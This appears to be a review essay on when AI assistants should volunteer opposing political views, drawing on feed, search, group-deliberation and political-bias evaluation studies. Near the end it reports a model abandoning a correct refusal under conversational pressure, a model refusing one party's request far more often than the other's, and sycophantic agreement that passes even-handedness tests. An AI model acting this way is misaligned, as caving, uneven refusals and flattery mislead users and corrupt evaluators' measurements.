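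However, only 28 people had the varied feed. Heitz and colleagues had recruited 265 people but kept only those who used the app a lot, typically for at least three hours, so the results would have excluded anyone who disliked a feed enough to stop reading. The app also hid which newspaper each article came from, so readers could not dismiss an argument because of its source, as they might on an ordinary news site.

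*It ain't easy* (2025) gave 715 people news with low, medium or high levels of "alternative voices" in a single session. The effects on tolerance, support for policies and political participation were very small at best, and the highest level may have made readers less satisfied. The Swiss result may differ because that study lasted five weeks, or partly because its sample was small and loyal. Designers should not promise that a few extra viewpoints will make anyone more tolerant.

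### Labels, hidden results and order

Search engines can influence what people read without removing anything. In *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues covered search results that agreed with the user's opinion with a warning about confirmation bias. Users could still click to reveal a result. They interacted less with the covered results, but this first experiment couldn't show whether that was because the warning made them think or because the results were harder to reach.

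The same group tested covering results and warning labels separately in a later paper, *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, with studies of 282 and 307 people. They concluded that covering results risks manipulating people, because it changes what they do without their deciding to. Warning labels alone encouraged users to choose for themselves to open fewer results that agreed with their views. The researchers recommend labels and other methods that help people think, rather than methods that steer them automatically.

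Labels can also show which side a search result takes. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023) labelled results about atheism, school uniforms and intellectual property as for, against or neutral. People who saw the labels clicked on a more varied set of results, but their opinions did not shift systematically. This is a good outcome if the aim is to inform people.

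The order of results seems to matter less than many designers assume. In 2021, Tim Draws and colleagues showed people with mild opinions search results that were balanced overall, but ranked one side's results higher for some participants. The order had no detectable effect on how people's attitudes changed. An exploratory analysis suggested that people shifted towards the view that was more common among the results they opened.

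This suggests that developers of assistants should focus first on what a reply contains, then on the order of its arguments. Order still matters because many people read only the start of a long reply, whereas a search user can open the fourth result without reading the first three. If the main argument against the user's view is in the sixth paragraph, many users will never see it.

### Five experiments on social media

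Tests on news sites mostly measure what people read. Five large field experiments on social media measured what happened to their political attitudes.

In 2018, the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues reported paying Americans to follow a Twitter account that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the opposing political side. In an experiment published in 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy offered Facebook users the chance to follow several liberal or conservative news outlets. Around the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to reduce how much consenting participants saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. They reported the results in 2023.

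The more recent experiments took place on X, formerly Twitter. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or contempt for democratic rules, then moved them down in some people's feeds and up in others'. In 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues published an experiment in which they had assigned users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one.

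| Experiment | People and duration | Change in what people saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 1,652 people, one month | 24 opposing messages a day | Republicans became 0.11 to 0.59 standard deviations more conservative; no significant change among Democrats |
| Levy | 37,494 people, about two months | News outlets from one side or the other | Opposing outlets made feelings about the other party slightly warmer, by about 0.03 standard deviations; no detectable change in opinions |
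| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 people, three months | Like-minded sources fell from 54% to 36% of the feed | No measurable change in eight attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 people, ten days | Fewer or more hostile political posts | Feelings about the other party became about 2 points out of 100 warmer or colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | About 5,000 people, seven weeks | Algorithmic or chronological feed | Switching to the algorithm moved some opinions in a conservative direction; switching it off did not reverse this |

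The experiment by Bail and colleagues is the best-known evidence for a "backfire" effect, in which exposure to the other side hardens people's views. The low estimate of 0.11 comes from comparing everyone the researchers invited to follow the account with everyone they didn't. The high estimate of 0.59 is for people who read the messages closely enough to answer every question about them.

### Why the experiments disagree

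The experiments showed people very different material. A politician's post often attacks the reader's own party, whereas a news outlet's feed includes ordinary reporting. Bail and colleagues may have measured how Republicans react to being scolded by prominent Democrats, and a designer could learn little from that about how people react to a civil argument. Piccardi and colleagues' result fits this explanation, because feelings changed when the amount of hostility changed. But the explanation is still a guess, because nobody ran the same experiment with polite and hostile messages from the same people.

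The studies also differed in how much choice people had over what they saw. Levy's participants decided whether to accept the offer and which of the suggested outlets to follow. Bail and colleagues paid people to follow an account without telling them beforehand what it would post. People who have agreed to hear from the other side may be more willing to listen, and may also be unlike most people.

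How many opposing views people see, and for how long, probably matters as well. Nyhan and colleagues changed people's Facebook feeds for three months, but much of what people see there has nothing to do with politics. The share of the feed from like-minded sources fell by 18 percentage points, while the share from opposing sources rose by only about 7, and the rest went to sources with no strong leaning. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of reducing like-minded content than about the effects of adding opposing views.

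The studies also found changes in different outcomes. Levy found that people's feelings about the other party changed but their political opinions did not, while Gauthier and colleagues found the reverse. Any claim that exposure increases or reduces polarisation therefore has to specify whether it means feelings or opinions. *Media Measurement Matters* reports different results for two ways of classifying people. When researchers used the media people said they preferred, news from the other side seemed able to persuade them. When they used records of what people had actually read, those with the most partisan reading habits changed little, and mainly in response to sources that already agreed with them.

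Levy's result and that of Nyhan and colleagues may both be right, since an effect as small as the one Levy found could easily go undetected in another study. Most of the effects are small in either direction. The evidence does not suggest that changing the mix of content will heal political divisions, and it gives only limited support to the fear that showing people the other side will make them worse.

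### What carries over to conversation

Unrequested views are both more useful and more annoying coming from an assistant than from a feed. An assistant can respond to the reason a user has just given for a belief, while a feed's recommender system can only infer that reason. The user can also argue back and find out whether the opposing case survives their best objection, which they can't do with a headline.

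People who avoid opposing views can glance at a disagreeable headline and scroll past it. But when an assistant puts a counterargument before the answer they wanted, they have to read it, tell the assistant to stop, or leave.

The findings about hostility and choice probably apply best to assistants, since they concern how people react to being contradicted and depend little on the layout of a feed. An assistant should state the other side's case without attacking the user's side, and ask before going into it at length. Garrett and Resnick (2011), in *Resisting Political Fragmentation on the Internet*, add that people want to hear their own opinions supported more than they want to avoid other opinions. So an assistant that says where the user is right has a fair chance of keeping them reading when it says what they have missed.

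Numbers from feeds don't transfer well to assistants. A λ of 0.75 has no obvious meaning in a dialogue, and a one-fifth drop in clicks on recommended articles doesn't predict how many people would abandon an assistant. It's also unclear what an assistant should count instead of clicks. A follow-up question about the opposing argument would be a good sign, but many people who found the argument useful would just say thanks.

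Designers most need to know how often an assistant should volunteer a counterargument, but none of these experiments varied the frequency. A rough calculation suggests doing it sparingly. Suppose each unrequested counterargument drives away 3% of the people who read it, a figure invented for illustration. Twelve in a row would then drive away 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%, of users. The benefit also shrinks with each one, because the first counterargument is usually the most important and the twelfth is likely to repeat an earlier one.

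### When to volunteer a counterargument

An assistant should therefore volunteer another view when leaving it out would mislead the user, and otherwise wait for the user to ask. The table applies this to common situations. These rules are inferences from evidence on news, search and social media, so developers should test them before relying on them.

| Situation | What the assistant should do | Example |
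|---|---|---|
| The user states something false that matters to the answer | Correct it, and do so more briefly if it comes up again | "I think climate change is mostly natural" |
| The user asks for agreement on a contested question | Include the most important consideration they have left out | "Raising the minimum wage just destroys jobs, right?" |
| The user asks an open question about values | Give a balanced answer, since there is no opinion to challenge | "Should the death penalty be abolished?" |
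| The user is about to make a decision based on one side of the case | Mention the strongest opposing point once | "I'm voting on a local wage increase tomorrow and I've only read the restaurant owners' leaflet" |
| The user wants a plain fact or a piece of one-sided writing | Do the task, and at most offer to list likely objections | "Help me write a letter to my councillor against the increase" |
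| The user has heard the point and wants to move on | Drop it until a new claim or question makes it relevant | "I know about the higher pay. Let's stick to jobs" |

The minimum-wage user might first ask the assistant to confirm their view and get a reply that mentions higher pay as well as job losses. If they then ask for Ohio's current minimum wage, the assistant should just tell them. If they ask for help with a letter to their councillor, it should write a good letter against the increase and offer to set out the objections the councillor will probably raise. Most people who want to win an argument would find that offer useful, even though it exposes them to opposing arguments. If they later write, "So we've established that it only destroys jobs", the assistant should disagree again, because that is a new claim about what the conversation has shown.

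An assistant that volunteers a point should normally do so right after answering the user's question. If the point comes first, the user has to read an argument they didn't ask for before getting their answer. If it comes after several paragraphs of agreement, many users won't reach it, and those who do may feel let down, as Munson and Resnick's challenge avoiders perhaps did. An exception is when the user's claim is simply wrong, because the correction is then the answer.

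Developers might want to adjust how often an assistant shows other views to suit each person. *Nudging towards news diversity* sets out a framework for personalised nudges of this kind in news. But an assistant that learns from users' reactions may learn to challenge people who seek out diverse views and probably know the other side already, while leaving alone those who avoid being challenged. It would then be sycophantic towards the people who hear the least disagreement. Adapting the length and manner of a challenge is safer than adapting whether to include one.

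### Letting users decide

Tintarev and colleagues built a news recommender that let users adjust λ. An assistant could offer a similar control in plain language, with options such as "Mention other views when they matter" or "Only when I ask". Bernstein and colleagues recommend making default settings visible so people can judge whether the results match what they want. They also report that transparency and control together can make a system seem more trustworthy, while the evidence for transparency alone is weaker. An assistant that tells users it has added an opposing point should therefore also let them turn such additions off.

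The default setting is harder to choose. Designers could respect people's choices by leaving the feature off until someone turns it on. But *Interested in diversity* (Bodó, Helberger and colleagues, 2019) found that younger and less educated users in the Netherlands saw more personalised news and showed little concern about whether it was diverse. A feature that is off by default will therefore mostly reach people who already look for other views.

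It is better to show opposing views by default, explain the feature the first time it affects an answer, and make it easy to turn off. A short explanation is enough, such as "I've included a point from the other side because you asked whether this was right. Tell me if you'd rather I didn't." Turning the feature off should stop the assistant from volunteering arguments on contested questions but not from correcting factual errors, because a user who opts out of debate hasn't asked the assistant to leave errors uncorrected.

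An assistant could also show people how one-sided their questions have been, much as the tightrope walker browser extension does with the news sites they visit. This would be riskier than counting site visits, because the assistant would have to build a record of someone's political opinions from private conversations. It should do so only when the user asks, and should not keep the record.

### Is an unrequested challenge paternalistic?

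Many people would object to an assistant offering views the user didn't request. An adult who asks about wages has not asked anyone to improve their thinking. If the assistant adds a counterargument because its developer believes people should hear both sides, the developer has replaced the user's judgement of what they need with its own. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the same tension in news between an editor's wish to diversify what people read and the reader's right to choose for themselves.

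The usual reply is that leaving views out also influences people. If a user ends a claim with "right?" and the assistant responds only with three examples of job losses, it influences the user at least as much as it would by mentioning higher pay. No reply can include everything, so the assistant has to select. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment gives this argument some support. X's users hadn't asked the algorithm to teach them about politics, and many probably saw it as a way to find interesting posts, but it still changed some of their opinions. The change lasted after they stopped using the algorithm, partly because they kept following accounts they had found through it.

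Supporters of this reply often overstate what it shows. An assistant can't avoid influencing people by saying less, but it doesn't follow that every kind of influence is equally acceptable, or that a developer may add whatever it thinks would do people good. A doctor can't describe an operation without influencing the patient, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to lecture the patient about religion.

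The charge of paternalism holds against some designs but not others. When a user asks whether a claim is right, a consideration against it is part of the answer, so including it isn't paternalistic. It is paternalistic to interrupt a recipe request with opposing views because the user said something partisan last week, or to keep returning to an argument that the user has understood and rejected. Covertly ranking down arguments that favour the user's opinion is worse, because the user never gets the chance to decide. Rieger and colleagues gave the same reason against covering search results.

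In a borderline case, a developer can consider how the user would react if the assistant explained why it included the sentence. Most people would accept "You asked whether it just destroys jobs, and this is the main reason to think it doesn't," even if they disagreed with the reason, but not "Our records suggest that you need to hear more from the other side." The assistant should leave the sentence out if the honest explanation would annoy the user more than the sentence itself.

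## Bringing other views into a discussion between people

In a group, an unwelcome argument can change how members see each other as well as the assistant. Suppose three members of a charity's board oppose raising its lowest wage, and the fourth privately favours it. If the assistant argues for the rise, the fourth member may be encouraged to speak, or the other three may wonder who prompted the argument. An assistant may also influence people who never use it, since Song and colleagues found that a chatbot's stance affected how readily students agreed with the next person they talked to.

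An assistant can bring other views into the board's discussion in four ways:

| Role | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Argues against the decision the group is heading for | "Before you vote, what did it cost to replace the staff who left last year?" |
| Minority voice | Passes on a member's private objection without naming them | The fourth member writes "We underpay people", and the assistant posts "Could low pay be one reason people leave?" |
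| Rewriter | Suggests a different wording before a member sends a message | "That's naive" becomes "I see that you want to keep good staff. I'm worried about the budget." |
| Drafter | Writes a statement for the group to rank and criticise | "We agree that too many staff leave. We disagree about whether higher pay is the best remedy." |

### Arguing against the group

Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan before they adopt it. The job is awkward for a person, who may not believe the argument and may annoy colleagues by making it. An AI model could make the argument instead, so that nobody has to risk their standing in the group.

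Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested the idea with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. Each group read eight profiles of criminal defendants, saw an AI model's recommendations, and predicted who would reoffend within two years. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the model's training data, and it was often wrong about them. Most groups also had a separate devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5. It argued against either the AI recommendation or the majority's initial opinion, and either posted three short objections at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

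Of these four designs, only the one that kept challenging the AI recommendation made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, probably no more than about seven percentage points. It could be due to chance, since the p-value was 0.047 and four designs were tested. Most of the gain came from cases like those in the model's training data, not from the defendants for whom the model's predictions were least accurate.

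Arguing against the majority made no significant difference. Majorities are often right, so an assistant that always opposes them has the same fault as one that opposes every user. Participants also noticed empty objections. Some groups decided to ignore the devil's advocate when it repeated itself, and one member wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own".

Chiang and colleagues did not ask directly about trust in the devil's advocate, but people rated the versions that replied throughout higher on quality and on how much it felt like collaborating. However, a developer who chose a design by how pleasant the teamwork felt would have rejected the one used by the most accurate groups. Members of those groups rated the information from their teammates as less useful than members of unassisted groups did (3.82 out of 5 compared with 4.41), and they gave their own performance the lowest ratings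 in the experiment.

An assistant can also draw out what group members know but haven't mentioned. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw only six of the ten facts about each candidate, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group had to pool its information to find the best one. After each message, GPT-5 scored how much each of three actions would help: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for an alternative because the group had agreed too quickly. It intervened only when the highest score was above 70 out of 100. It didn't know the facts about the candidates or which one was best.

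All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of assisted groups and 32.6% of unassisted ones. The rate for assisted groups was the same whether the assistant wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the devil's advocate messages, because every assisted group could get all three kinds of message. The analysis also left out 42 groups in which someone never cast a final vote, so it would have missed anyone who quit out of annoyance.

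People who saw shared messages rated the assistant higher on seven of eight questions than those who got private ones, especially on whether it felt like a collaborator. These ratings are the study's closest measure of trust in the assistant. Some people who got private messages disliked that the assistant told each member something different. Ratings of the discussion itself, including mutual respect, did not differ between assisted and unassisted groups, so this assistant doesn't seem to have harmed the teamwork.

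The hiring task had a correct answer, but what the charity's board owes its lowest-paid workers is partly a question of values. On questions like that, an assistant can look for arguments nobody has raised. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised trials of a bot that did this in ten-minute discussions about using AI in healthcare. The bot broadened the range of arguments even when it was labelled as an AI. Looking for missing arguments, unlike opposing the majority, also gives the assistant a reason to stop once it has nothing new to add.

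### Speaking for the person who disagrees

People who disagree with their boss may keep quiet because they fear the consequences, even if they have many arguments. Researchers call the feeling that one can speak up without being punished *psychological safety*. An assistant might provide some of this safety by raising the objection for them.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in South Korea. Each group of four had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus. The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions steered seniors towards the safe option and juniors towards the ambitious one.

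Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the assistant posted its own counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send private messages to the assistant, which reworded them and posted them as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about the private channel, and they could not tell which counterarguments had come from the junior because the assistant kept posting its own as well.

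Lee and colleagues expected the private channel to make juniors feel safest, but it had the opposite effect:

| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No assistant | Assistant's own counterarguments | Private messages relayed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

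Interviews suggest this happened because seniors found the assistant easy to dismiss, so juniors watched the group ignore their own arguments. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, gives the same explanation. Juniors also had to wait up to eight messages for the assistant to speak, and the discussion might have moved on by then. When the assistant made only its own arguments, nobody risked having their opinion dismissed in the same way, and some juniors felt less alone. Neither version gave juniors much power, since about 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

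Only 12 juniors used each version, so the exact figures are uncertain. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), found higher satisfaction with the assistant that made its own arguments in a study of 48 people. Its averages for juniors match those in the larger study so closely that it probably describes the same groups, so it is probably not independent support. It also reports that those juniors rated their psychological safety at 3.67 without the assistant, so the 4.08 in the table was a small rise for them rather than a fall, although it was not statistically significant.

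The closest measure of trust in the assistant was fairness. Juniors rated fairness 5.58 when the assistant made its own arguments and 4.00 when it also relayed theirs. Juniors with the private channel also felt less supported by their teammates. Nobody measured what seniors would think of the assistant, or of the junior, after learning about the channel. In a real workplace, seniors would probably learn about it, at least from the product's help page.

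A dissenter's identity is also hard to keep secret in a small group. If three of four board members have said they oppose the pay rise, they can easily guess who objected to their view, especially if the objection mentions something only the fourth member knows. A well-meant question such as "You've been quiet, what do you think?" can also expose a lone dissenter, who must then speak up or lie.

A safer design would have the assistant raise the main opposing arguments itself, before anyone has committed to a position. Any private channel should be known and open to every member, and the sender should approve the wording of each message. These suggestions are based on how the experiment failed, but they need testing.

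### Rewording what people send each other

An assistant can also help two people hear each other without contributing an argument of its own. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for online chats. In some pairs, one person got help from GPT-3. At every other turn, it offered three new versions of that person's message before it was sent. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original.

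Writers accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners benefited most, rating the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they had felt heard and understood. Partners also scored about 2.5 points higher on *democratic reciprocity*, the willingness to respect political opponents and listen to their views. The reciprocity gain was about 6 points in conversations that included all four planned suggestions, but only 44% of participants had conversations that long. The writers did not rate the conversation higher, but their reciprocity rose about as much as their partners' did.

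The assistant changed opinions of gun laws no more than an ordinary chat did, as the researchers intended. They found no effect nearly three months later. They measured respect between people but reported nothing about trust in the assistant. It is also unclear whether partners would have felt as well understood if they had known that a model wrote the sentence expressing understanding.

Argyle and colleagues checked that the rewritten messages stayed on the same topics as the originals, but a message can do that and still misrepresent its writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking readers what they inferred about the writers. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, then edited an AI version until it reflected their view.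 About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing which was which.

The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, as well as friendlier and less angry. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme, yet they preferred the AI paragraph 63% of the time and edited it only 23% of the time. Neither warning writers about the distortion nor instructing the model to preserve their position made a reliable difference. A trained filter reduced the distortion, but people liked the resulting text less.

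Other readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more, particularly when the distortion was greater. So a rewriting assistant can create unwarranted trust between people by giving a false impression of them. The distortion was smaller when the model reworded a full paragraph than when it wrote one from a few notes or a rating. An assistant like Argyle and colleagues', which suggests small changes to a finished message, may therefore do less harm.

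Removing a writer's anger matters as well. If a cleaner writes to the charity's board about living on its lowest wage, the anger is part of what the board needs to hear. The assistant could offer a calmer version, but it should show the original beside it and not change the claims or how strongly the writer holds them.

### Drafting a statement the group can accept

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. It works in rounds:

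1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the leading statements.
5. People rank these statements themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
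6. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and people rank those too.

The voting rule in the fourth step has to work even when some drafts are nearly identical. Suppose three people prefer statement A and two prefer statement B. If the model writes three versions of A and each supporter favours a different one, a simple count of first choices would give each version one vote, and B would win with two. Tessler and colleagues used a rule based on people's whole rankings, so near-copies can't split the vote.

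To compare the system with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals and couldn't revise their statements after criticism. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. According to the article's summary, they also seemed fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

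People also agreed more after using the machine. The researchers measured agreement as the gap in size between the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. It did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so the increase seems to have come from the common statement rather than from exposure to other views.

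To see how much weight the minority's view received, the researchers used software that places each text on a line from one side of the question to the other. They then treated the group statement as a mixture:

$$\text{statement} = w \times \text{minority position} + (1-w) \times \text{majority position}$$

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight *w* was 0.29 in the first statements, exactly proportional to their size, and 0.36 after the criticisms. On a scale with the minority at −1 and the majority at +1, this increase would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, a little closer to the minority. People's opinions more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

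The system also helped a more representative group of 200 people find common ground in a three-week online citizens' assembly. On one of the nine questions, support for raising the minimum wage went from 77% to 85%, though the evidence for this change was marginal. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the system's statements had caused such shifts. But the assembly left out the expert testimony that such events normally include, and the system doesn't check facts. If five people who wrongly think climate change is mostly natural used it, they could get a clear, fair statement of that view that is popular with the group.

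The main results cover how strongly participants endorsed the statements and how highly they rated their quality, but not whether they trusted the machine or each other. Participants endorsed the statements even though they knew an algorithm had written them.

Critics object to the goal more than to the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, since Habermas did not think people should design a discussion to end in agreement. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. Those relationships get little support when everyone writes privately to a machine. Tessler and colleagues accept that their method may miss what people gain from meeting. The later *Habermolt* (2026) moves even further from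 direct discussion, proposing AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf because reading and replying takes more time than many people have.

The objection about consensus is strongest for questions like the death penalty. Everyone in a group might endorse "The justice system must do all it can to avoid executing innocent people", but supporters and abolitionists would still disagree about whether to execute the guilty. Scoring statements by endorsement can favor ones like this, which leave out the disagreement. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of a continuing disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) likewise suggests that a statement could include both what the group agrees on and what it doesn't.

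Developers should make that the standard form on questions of value. For the death penalty, the statement might say: "We agree that courts sometimes convict innocent people. Three of us think better safeguards could make executions acceptable, and two of us think nothing could." If the group's members have hidden their opinions from each other, even those numbers might reveal someone's opinion, so the statement could leave them out.

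### An assistant among the people someone follows

On social media, an assistant could appear as one more voice among the people a user follows. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how strongly they believed a true or false political statement on a subject such as immigration or inflation. They then saw three responses and could change their rating. In the control group, all three came from other participants. In the other group, one came from a language model that had been told whether the statement was true and tailored its argument to the person's likely news sources and style of reasoning. Participants then chose three of six accounts to follow, and repeated the whole process three times.

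Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the model and 0.10 without it. One table in the paper swaps these two figures. The effect is modest but useful for one short message. Personalisation may not explain it, because the comparison was with no model rather than with an impersonal one.

The evidence that people sought out the model is less clear. In the group that saw it, 70.2% followed it at least once, but picking three of the six accounts at random each round would give an 87.5% chance of doing so. About 38% followed it in all three rounds, compared with 12.5% by chance, though some of them may have kept an earlier choice out of habit. Many people seem to have liked the model, while a sizeable minority seem to have avoided it.

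Proma and colleagues also report that people who saw the model went on to follow more accurate *humans*. On a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the people they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control group. The true difference is probably smaller, because the calculation favours the model. If someone followed the model, the researchers removed it and averaged the two remaining people. In the control group, they removed the most accurate of the three people and averaged the other two.

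Following an account is a reasonable sign of trust, but the researchers did not ask people how much they trusted the model or each other. They told everyone beforehand that a bot might be present, yet only 51% of those who saw one said afterwards that they had. The result is therefore hard to apply to an honest product, which would label the bot. People who mistook the bot for another voter might also start to doubt the real voters in the discussion.

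## Testing whether the design works and keeps trust

Much of the evidence for these designs comes from older models, milder topics or other products, so a developer has to test them in its own assistant. Testing in two stages saves money and spares users the worst versions. First, a program sends the assistant many test questions, and another model grades the answers. Versions that pass then go to a trial with users, because an automated grader can't measure whether people trusted an answer or learned anything from it.

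### Matching requests from opposed sides

An assistant is *even-handed* if it helps equally well with matching requests from opposed political sides. One way to test this is with *paired prompts*. A tester writes two requests that differ only in the side they favour, such as "Write a persuasive essay for raising the minimum wage" and "Write a persuasive essay against raising the minimum wage", and a grader compares the answers. An assistant does badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

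Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, for tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for even-handedness, mention of opposing perspectives, and refusals. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. However, Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its assistant) and the other models with one. It found that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

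Scores have since risen. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By October the company was reporting 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That website, which is largely machine-run, found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the 99% result on the Anthropic pages it checked, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise is real improvement. Changing the grader can be enough to change scores, as Anthropic warned when it replaced the grader in its harmful-request tests for Claude Opus 4.8.

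The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 pairs of its own. One grader from outside Anthropic passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34. Passing 34 out of 36 is consistent with a true pass rate of about 82% to 98%, so a few dozen pairs are enough to detect a large imbalance but not to distinguish a good assistant from a very good one.

Repeating each prompt also helps. The site sent the model GPT-6 Luna two versions of a request for an email to a neighbour, ten times each. Luna declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. At those rates, a tester who tried each version only once would see equal treatment about a third of the time.

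### What a high score can hide

An assistant that always agrees with the user could pass a paired-prompt test. Suppose one user asks, "Raising the minimum wage just destroys jobs, right?" and another asks, "Raising the minimum wage just lifts people out of poverty, right?" If the assistant agrees with both, with equal warmth and detail, it has treated the two sides alike but shown neither user another view. In Anthropic's 2025 results, Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but mentioned opposing perspectives in only 35% of its answers. Leaving out opposing views is reasonable in a persuasive essay but not in an answer to a leading question, so a team should report results for the two kinds of request separately.

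The score also doesn't show which side the failures favour. If 94% of 1,350 pairs pass, about 81 fail. Those failures might favour each side about equally, which suggests carelessness, or 75 of them might favour the same side, which suggests a slant. The team should count how many failures favour each side.

The team should leave settled facts out of the paired set and grade answers about them for accuracy instead. Anthropic's graders look for similar strength of evidence in both answers, which would reward false balance on a question like the cause of recent warming.

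Automated graders need checking as well. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise, but two models can make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. People from both sides should regrade a sample, particularly since OvertonBench's automated judge ranked a model first that human raters had ranked seventh.

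Anthropic's paired test covers only one reply to a short prompt, so it can't detect an assistant that gives in to pressure later in a conversation. In separate tests of longer conversations about influence operations, Anthropic found a few in which Opus 4.8 correctly refused a request and then reversed itself under pressure. A team can extend the paired test by having a simulated user push back equally hard on both sides for five turns.

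### Making the question more loaded

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of how well a model copes with slanted questions. It covers 100 topics, with five versions of each question that run from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded". A model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, looking for five faults:

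| Fault | How it might appear in a reply to the minimum-wage message |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's view | Putting "destroys jobs" in scare quotes |
| Escalating | "Yes, these job-killing laws are a disaster" |
| Giving a personal opinion | "I think the minimum wage should go up" |
| Covering one side | Describing job losses and leaving out higher pay |
| Refusing without good reason | "I can't discuss political topics" |

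The escalation measure would catch some of the sycophancy that paired prompts miss. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal wording had the largest effect. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. When bias did appear, it usually took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or escalation.

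OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers is more informative. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that politics, public policy and social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai. If the share were similar for ChatGPT, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of political answers, or about one in 600, which is still rare.

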